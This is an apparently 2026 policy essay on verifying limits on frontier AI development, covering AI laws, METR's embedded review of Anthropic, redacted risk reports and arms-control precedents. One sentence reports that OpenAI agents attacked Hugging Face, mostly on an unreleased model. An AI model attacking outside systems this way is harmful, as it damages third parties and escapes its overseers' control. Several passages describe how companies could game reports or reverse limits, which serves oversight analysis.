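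If training methods become six times as efficient each year, developers would have methods about 2.4 times as efficient after a six-month ceiling and six times as efficient after a year-long one. If they also kept buying chips, the first training run after the ceiling lifted would combine both gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also raised the concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

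Larsen and colleagues point out that the stored methods could also be leaked or stolen, and that a company that broke the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would otherwise have been. They add that almost every way of slowing AI down stores something that could be used later. A company that moves chips from research to other uses can move them back. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company uses its newest model for AI research, which leaves a finished model ready for that use.

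They support the loss limit anyway, even in its simplest form, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. A delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and the companies might lift the limit gradually or never. They are less confident that the limit would work for long, because existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That AI could probably build smarter successors despite the limit.

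Their preferred fix is to limit research on pretraining methods as well as training runs. That would shrink the overhang, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on training compute or pretraining loss. A large run uses thousands of chips for months, whereas a new training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher tried on a small model. An auditor would have to know what the company's researchers, and increasingly its AI agents, were working on.

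## Legal duties, audits and inspectors inside companies

An auditor can learn what a company's researchers are working on only if a law or a contract provides access. Under the laws in force in December 2026, governments receive documents and, in Europe, have the right to test models. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, has had deeper access to Anthropic than any of these laws provides, but the agreement let the company remove anything confidential from the published report.

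### From duty to penalty

External controls mostly work as a chain of steps. Suppose lawmakers are worried about models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. The law creates a duty. Any developer that trains a model above a certain size must test it for this ability before release.
2. The developer reports its results to a regulator or publishes them.
3. Someone independent tests the model, or at least checks how the developer tested it.
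4. The regulator finds that the developer has or has not met its duty.
5. If it has not, the regulator imposes a penalty, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

Many laws do not require an independent test, so the regulator has little to compare a developer's report with except the developer's other documents. A company can also avoid the whole process by never declaring a model, which leaves the regulator with no report to check.

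### Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more power than any American law on frontier AI gives a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the model through an online interface, or for the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks the same fine as one that breaks a safety duty.

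Lying to the Commission is therefore risky, but the Commission needs a reason to investigate. Unless it opens an evaluation, it works from documents the developer wrote.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on requiring AI developers to publish reports and plans. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. It gives no state official the power to test a model, so the state is most likely to discover a false report through an employee.

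New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them each year.

States can weaken such laws or remove the duties in them, even when the AI systems they govern haven't changed. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version, which mainly requires notices, dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

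### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of independent board members oversees all of it.

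The accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no set testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June 2026 that would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

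The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The original text barred states from adding their own obligations in those areas. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a revised outline from 19 November would let stronger state laws remain in force, though the full text is not yet public.

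Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with majorities of 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

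| Rule | What outsiders can check | What they take on the company's word | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on demand, and the model itself if the Commission opens an evaluation | Training compute, and whether the developer declared every model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Whether the company published its plan and reports | Test results, incident reports, risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
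| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The same, plus whatever the new state office learns | Mostly the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Whatever the company or its chosen auditor publishes | Everything else | None |

A fine F deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could earn an extra $100 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing a model a month early. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so it deters the company if the chance of detection is above one in six. A single Californian fine of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. Lawsuits, bad publicity and resignations add to the cost of getting caught, so real companies have more to lose than the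 fine. But all of these also depend on p, which stays low if nobody tests the model.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) set out the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
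- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
- A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work.
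- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed a threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but suggests no thresholds.

Amodei also wants states to be free to go further, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply.

The newsletter thezvi supports most of this but says a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports. It points out that Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from the safety policy the company actually follows. It also questions what would force a company to act on an audit that finds problems.

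Some evidence supports the worry about reports. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. However, METR caught the problem and published it, so a weak report may still be useful if someone qualified reviews it.

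Giving a regulator the power to block a model would answer the question about force, but an earlier proposal from Anthropic included much less of that power. The blog Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress and that leaked in October. Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and a federal judge would have had to agree. The risk would have had to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Testers would find that standard hard to meet, because tests show what a model can do but seldom show that someone is about to do it. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead later said that the company would revise that part.

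Two other critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

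*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes extracts showing that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, records of how much code staff produced, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined a few of its requests for information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the assessment rests on the company's records and what its staff said.

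METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and its team was not unanimous. The estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

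The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which an outsider with only that report could not have known.

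METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides when it has been reached, so this finding matters for any system that relies on companies' own thresholds.

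### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

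Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, worsening the danger METR was describing. This is a serious argument, because the best evidence of why research is accelerating comes close to explaining how to accelerate it. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

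Readers therefore have to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic's records. METR reported that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, which suggests that its conclusions depended a good deal on what the company supplied. It could check the records against one another and against the interviews for inconsistencies, but it could not rule out a project that appeared in neither.

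A government could obtain more information. Thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the unredacted report without making it public. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised many investigations of technology companies.

### Embedded evaluators

METR's assessment was a single project with an end date, while embedded evaluators stay at the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called these evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to admitting them.

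Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, announced on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

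This should give outsiders more than the earlier agreement did, if the redactions stay narrow. Thezvi argues that the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because evaluators' work exposes trade secrets. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers, and the lowest covers narrow investigations whose authors need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

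Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company every day, can see whether staff follow its published safety procedures, whether an incident was reported to the regulator, and whether a safeguard that passed its test in March is still running in June. Ordinary audits are poorly suited to checking the last of these because their findings go out of date within weeks. Embedded evaluators can also talk to engineers who would never call a hotline.

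The evaluators are much less able to establish that something is absent. Six people cannot follow every experiment at a company where AI agents write much of the code, and like any other testers, they have difficulty showing that a model lacks an ability. The ban on seeing model architecture may also limit them. If it covers the number of parameters, they cannot independently work out how much computing a training run should have needed, and can only compare the company's figures with one another. A rival state would gain little from this arrangement, since it would have to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

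### How would anyone know a company had paused?

OpenAI disclosed its September pause in the same statement that proposed limits on superintelligence. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust OpenAI about what was running beforehand, what stopped, and whether similar work continued elsewhere. Power readings would probably not help, because a company that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers and draw about as much power as before. The best evidence would be records of which jobs ran on which chips. An embedded evaluator could inspect those records if the company had kept them.

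A delay is harder to verify than a stoppage because an outsider must know what the company had planned as well as what it did. Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts.

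The delay is better supported than a claim in an ordinary announcement, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In that prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. The legal risk leads even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, to believe that the schedule changed in some way. Securities law did more than any AI law to make this safety claim credible.

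Companies could make future delays easier to check by giving evaluators their training schedules in advance, or by publishing a hash of each schedule and revealing the schedule later. Either method would establish the original date but not why it changed, so a company whose chips arrived late could still say it had waited out of caution.

The delay was also only partial. UA.News reports that smaller internal research continued, which Amodei said would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. An evaluator could confirm the staff moves from personnel records, and they may be better evidence of a change in priorities than the delay itself.

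### The 14-day rule

When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

The effect of such a wait depends on how often new models appear. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Those dates suggest a new model roughly every six weeks, so a 14-day wait would cover about a third of the time each model is the newest. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require are longer than the interval between models, so researchers would usually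 be working with a model one or two versions old. But the legal wait would apply only to a "much more capable" model, and three small improvements might each avoid it.

Under the 14-day rule, the starting date is hard to police because training has several stages, and a company could find a partly trained model useful long before declaring it finished. The exemption is also hard to police because research that makes a model better at finding errors in its own code could improve both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that nobody has said who checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. Such a log would be simple to keep, and an evaluator could sample it much as inspectors would sample training records.

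### Models that never go on sale

Rules that apply when a model is released don't cover models that companies use only internally. METR's assessment suggests these internal models matter a great deal. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran mostly on an unreleased model.

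The EU AI Act mainly covers models that developers place on the market and largely leaves out earlier research and testing. Most of its duties may therefore not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. But these summaries come from the developers themselves, and nobody outside the company tests the model.

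Amodei's principles would extend risk assessments, and the regulator's power to block a model, to internal use, so the regulator would need to know that a model existed. Brinsa suggests that the day a model becomes available to most of a company's employees is important, since the public may not hear of the model for months. An evaluator embedded in the company would know when that happened, but a customer would not.

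### Staffing and capture

METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. Repeating it twice a year at the five model developers that signed the White House accord would take about six full-time people. The cost would be trivial for the industry, but each person would need enough expertise to argue with a frontier laboratory about its own data. Amodei's tests would also cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

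Experts who can audit frontier AI companies are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers and worries more about this shortage than about rising capabilities alone. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Licensing private auditors would not solve the shortage quickly, because they would hire from the same small group of experts as regulators and AI companies.

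Scarcity also makes regulatory capture more likely, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, sometimes because they helped write the rules or employ most of the people who understand them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Tech Trenches argues more concretely that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests, resident evaluators and a waiting period, while a challenger near the frontier must pay the same overhead with far less money.

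Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These thresholds would reduce the burden on start-ups and other smaller firms but do little for a well-funded rival just above them. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts that this is regulatory capture, because capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public. The leaked draft bill weakens that argument somewhat, since the public learned its terms only by accident.

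Like regulators, evaluators can be captured by the companies they review. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who can't do their work without access. METR takes no money from the companies and has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's February and August risk reports, so there is little sign that it has become lenient. But a company that disliked those findings could give the next evaluator less access. If the law let a regulator assign evaluators and set their access, an evaluator would no longer risk its access by publishing a critical report.

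## How arms control checked limits built into weapons and reactors

Since the 1970s, nuclear agreements have produced several cases in which one country had to verify that a rival's bombers, missile tubes or reactor lacked a certain capability. These cases are the closest precedents for verifying a limit built into an AI system. The states had much less to rely on than evaluators inside an AI company, who work where the company has agreed to admit them and under laws that bind both sides.

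### Bombers that had to look different

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. It capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400 in total, later falling to 2,250. The treaty gave neither side the right to send inspectors to the other's bases. Each relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites, and Article XV banned both sides from interfering with these or deliberately hiding things from them.

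Satellite images show how many aircraft there are but not what they are equipped to carry. The SALT II treaty therefore counted every aircraft of a listed bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. If an air force turned some bombers into tankers, a painted stripe would tell the tankers apart but leave them able to drop bombs. Removing the bomb bay and sealing the fuselage would be visible and would also take away that ability. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers that shared a design with one of its bombers, and it agreed to give them functionally related differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

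The rule was looser for existing bombers, such as the American B-52, that might carry cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Bombers without the missiles only had to have "externally observable differences" from bombers with them. The United States gave its missile-carrying B-52Gs a rounded fairing where the wing meets the body, which identified them but had no effect on what any B-52 could carry.

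SALT II also counted launchers by type. Once a country had developed and tested one launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted, so nobody had to work out what each one could do. A similar rule for AI would treat every copy of a model as having any ability that anyone had gotten one copy to show.

Cruise missiles were much harder to limit than bombers. According to the foreword to Huisken's monograph on SALT II, nobody could reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead by inspecting it from outside, watching its test flights or noting what carried it. AI models pose much the same difficulty. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both honoured it until 1986.

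### The dispute over converted submarines and bombers

New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, of which 700 could be deployed. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by making it incapable of nuclear use, if the other side could confirm the result.

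The United States used this provision for 56 submarine launch tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers. According to researcher Pavel Podvig's analysis *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018), the United States removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. On the bombers, it cut the nuclear arming circuits and removed the switches that prepare a weapon for arming.

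In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that either conversion had worked (TASS, *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*). A year later, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov accused the United States of refusing to provide a verifiable way to rule out reversing the conversions (MPR News, *Russian official*, 2019). He said a reversal could add up to 1,286 warheads, which would nearly double the permitted number.

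The treaty's wording was part of the problem. The US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, explains that a country could develop its own conversion procedure and use it without waiting for the other side's agreement. It did have to demonstrate the procedure if asked, exhibit the first converted item of each type and answer questions in a joint commission. Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because a missile could still go into the tubes. He softened this view when he found that the treaty listed several permitted procedures and let a country choose any of them. He understood that the treaty allowed this flexibility partly because Russia had complained about the cost of an earlier treaty's stricter rules.

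According to Vaddi and Acton's *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), a steel closure blocked inspectors' view into each tube, and the United States would not let them verify that the parts underneath were gone. Vaddi and Acton think the United States acted in good faith, but they would probably have raised the same objections in Russia's place.

The United States had already used a better method when it turned four older missile submarines into cruise missile carriers. It made every launch tube shorter and narrower so that a ballistic missile would no longer fit, and Russia accepted that the tubes could not launch one. Inspectors can confirm the size of the tubes without learning anything secret about the launch equipment.

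The United States would not remove the converted bombers' attachment points for nuclear weapons because they also hold ordinary weapons. Russia proposed keeping the bombers at bases with no nuclear facilities, which Vaddi and Acton interpret as a tacit admission that no technical solution existed. The proposal would have replaced a doubtful built-in limit with an external control. The United States rejected it, although Russia had accepted another American bomber, the B-1B, as non-nuclear partly because it was based separately.

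The United States replied that the treaty never required the submarine tube conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes while the treaty lasted. This was a reasonable legal answer, but it meant that the limit depended on inspections continuing. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty and accused the United States of a "material breach". The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's claims false and said the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures for the tubes. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) quotes analysts who thought the suspension was really about the war in Ukraine.

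The United States also lost information when Russia stopped sending the required notifications, which the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) describes as a principal means of learning about Russia's own conversions. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no binding cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. By then Congress had set aside $62 million, none of it available before March 2026, to let the submarine tubes take missiles again, confirming Russia's claim that the conversion was reversible.

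### Concrete and centrifuges in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers used both kinds of limit on two routes to a bomb. One route was to make plutonium in an unfinished reactor at Arak, which was designed to use heavy water and natural uranium, a combination well suited to the purpose. The deal required Iran to remove the reactor's calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels, and fill its openings with concrete so that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could verify that it was permanently unusable. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016, before the United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran was then to rebuild the reactor to a design that would make much less plutonium.

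The other route was uranium enrichment, which the deal restricted by rule. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The enrichment centrifuges still worked, and inspectors monitored them, including the surplus machines in storage.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. In July 2019 Iran exceeded both the stockpile and the enrichment limits, and the IAEA confirmed each breach within days. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60% and had begun to restrict inspectors' access. The monitoring alerted other governments promptly, as intended, but could not make Iran keep to the limits. The Arak reactor had still not started up when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

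Filling the reactor vessel with concrete may have been less of an obstacle than it looked. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in a television interview that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the reactor's tubes and kept quiet so that nobody would ask it to fill those with concrete too. If that is true, the inspectors had correctly verified that one vessel was useless without learning how quickly Iran could replace its parts. Even so, Iran would have had to install the replacement in a large, closely watched reactor building, whereas it could raise its enrichment level with machines it was already running.

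### Checking a plant against its drawings

The IAEA starts checking what a nuclear plant can do while it is being built, because concrete soon covers much of what inspectors need to see. A country under its standard safeguards must submit the plant's design, and inspectors visit to compare the building with the drawings, a process called design information verification. They look for pipes, rooms or openings missing from the drawings, and work out where someone could divert nuclear material and where to put cameras and seals. The visits continue through the plant's life because owners make changes.

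Arak illustrates why the timing of inspections matters. Iran kept inspectors out for about a year while it was building the reactor, and by early 2009 a finished roof blocked the IAEA's satellite view. Inspectors got back in that August. A month later Iran admitted that it was building an undeclared enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which inspectors could not have found by comparing declared buildings with their drawings.

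For an AI model, the equivalent of the drawings would be the declared data, filter and training code. Inspectors would do best to check these during training, because afterwards nobody can tell from the weights which documents the developer removed. CSET has suggested a similar approach for AI in weapons, in which inspectors would select the parts of a drone that AI must not control, such as those that fire, and check only these "verification zones". They could also look for AI chips and see what each one is connected to. A hash of the approved software would then reveal later changes. Inspectors would not have to judge how capable the AI is, but CSET cautions that nobody yet knows whether the methods are technically viable or practical in the field.

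### What made a limit checkable

Rivals most readily accepted limits that had visible effects, took a long time to reverse and applied to things inspectors could count. AI systems lack some of these properties.

| Limit | What an inspector can see | Reversing it | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed submarine tube | That a missile does not fit | Rebuild the tube | Easy |
| Capped submarine tube | A steel cover | Replace the parts and remove the cover | Easy |
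| Arak reactor core | Concrete in the vessel | Make or buy a new vessel and install it | Easy, except for spare parts |
| Filtered model weights | Nothing that reveals the gap | Retrain, possibly in a day | Practically impossible |
| Chip with circuits disabled at the factory | Its measured speed | Very hard for the owner | Possible with a register |
| Chip limited by software | Its measured speed on that day | Find a flaw in the software | Possible with a register |

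**Visibility.** An inspector can read every number in a model's weights without learning whether the model contains knowledge of virology. A hash of the weights identifies the model, much as the fairing identified a missile-carrying B-52, but does not show what the model can do. Nobody has found a functionally related difference for weights, meaning a feature that anyone can observe and that shows the ability is gone. Chips are easier to check, because an inspector can run one and measure its speed. But from a satellite, a data centre full of restricted chips looks the same as one full of unrestricted chips.

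New START's rules for destroying weapons aimed to prevent reversal. *New START ABA* explains that a country eliminating a bomber could cut off a wing or the tail, but not at an assembly joint, where mechanics could reattach it. The pieces then had to lie in the open for 60 days. The treaty also counted a weapon as eliminated if it was "disabled beyond repair", which included cases where the cost made repair impractical. By this standard, the filtered models described earlier are closer to the bolted tubes than to the narrowed ones, because an attacker with the right texts can retrain them in a day. Circuits that a chipmaker has permanently disabled would probably meet the standard.

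New START tracked weapons by giving every missile and bomber its own identifier. Each side updated its full list every six months, reported most changes within five days, and gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch. The chip register that Baker and colleagues propose would be similar, though Nvidia's shipments for 2023 alone were about 5,000 times the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and bombers. The main problem would be chips that never entered the register, because random checks cannot find them. Size matters less, because random checks work almost as well on large numbers as on small ones.

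Copies of a model's weights are much harder to count than Iran's spare tubes, which Iran had to buy and store somewhere. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer that publicly deleted an unfiltered model could keep a perfect copy at almost no cost, so an inspector who watched the deletion would learn very little.

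### Cautions from work on AI agreements

Harack and colleagues build their proposals around chips for similar reasons, because a chip is a physical object and so easier to control than data or algorithms. They warn that satellites and spies can reveal broad features of a country's computing, such as its investment in power supplies, but can't reliably show what its chips are calculating. SALT II could rely mainly on satellites because bombers could be counted from space, but an AI treaty would need far more cooperation from the inspected country.

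That cooperation exposes secrets. The United States refused to show Russian inspectors the inside of its converted tubes, and both countries kept inspectors out of the shipyards where they overhauled submarines. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about data centres, partly because cryptography already supports checks between computers across the internet. Cryptography could confirm that a declared program ran without revealing the program's contents, while inspectors had no equivalent method for submarines.

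Baker and colleagues, whose scheme combines six layers of evidence, use the history of arms control both as a reason to expect cooperation and as a source of methods. Bitter rivals reached agreements fairly quickly after the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a serious AI incident could have a similar effect. They also borrow a rule from nuclear non-proliferation that lets inspectors presume a country refusing to cooperate has something to hide. This would help with model weights, where direct proof of cheating may be impossible to get. However, the presumption needs to be backed by some penalty. In February 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach of New START for blocking inspections, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty less than two weeks later.

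## The case for and against each approach

The limit on American submarine tubes lasted only while both governments kept to New START. Supporters of built-in limits on AI want them to keep working after an agreement collapses or a regulator loses interest. Supporters of external control want rules that people can correct. These aims conflict because making a limit hard to remove also makes it hard to correct.

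### The case for building the limit in

Most laws work by threatening to punish people who break them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that FlexHEG, a guarantee processor sealed in with an AI chip, could work "where conventional deterrence fails". Their examples are terrorists who do not care about punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Punishment also does little good when the harm, such as a pandemic, is too large to repair.

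Tegmark and Omohundro write that if chips ran only software that carried a proof of safety, the system would guarantee compliance "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but by making violations physically impossible. They compare this with drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine. Society would still agree on the safety standards for AI, but the chips would enforce them, so officials would not have to detect or investigate violations.

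The scheme would also bind dishonest users. Someone who downloaded an open model and stripped out its safeguards would still need hardware to run it, and the hardware would block it. This depends on a check built into every powerful chip and a definition of harm precise enough for a proof, and neither exists today.

Keep the Future Human argues, more practically, that so few companies make advanced AI chips that officials could verify a legal cap on computing with the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies", without monitoring ordinary users. The essay reserves hard caps for development it says governments should prohibit outright, mainly runaway progress to superintelligence. For existing powerful general systems, which involve many grey areas, it recommends strong institutions instead.

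Chips could also make promises between states harder to break. In one version of FlexHEG, the chips enforce a shared set of rules, and several major states must sign any change to them. A powerful state could not then drop the rules suddenly. It could still leave gradually by making chips without the guarantee processor, so Petrie and colleagues accept that such an agreement could not bind chip-making states permanently.

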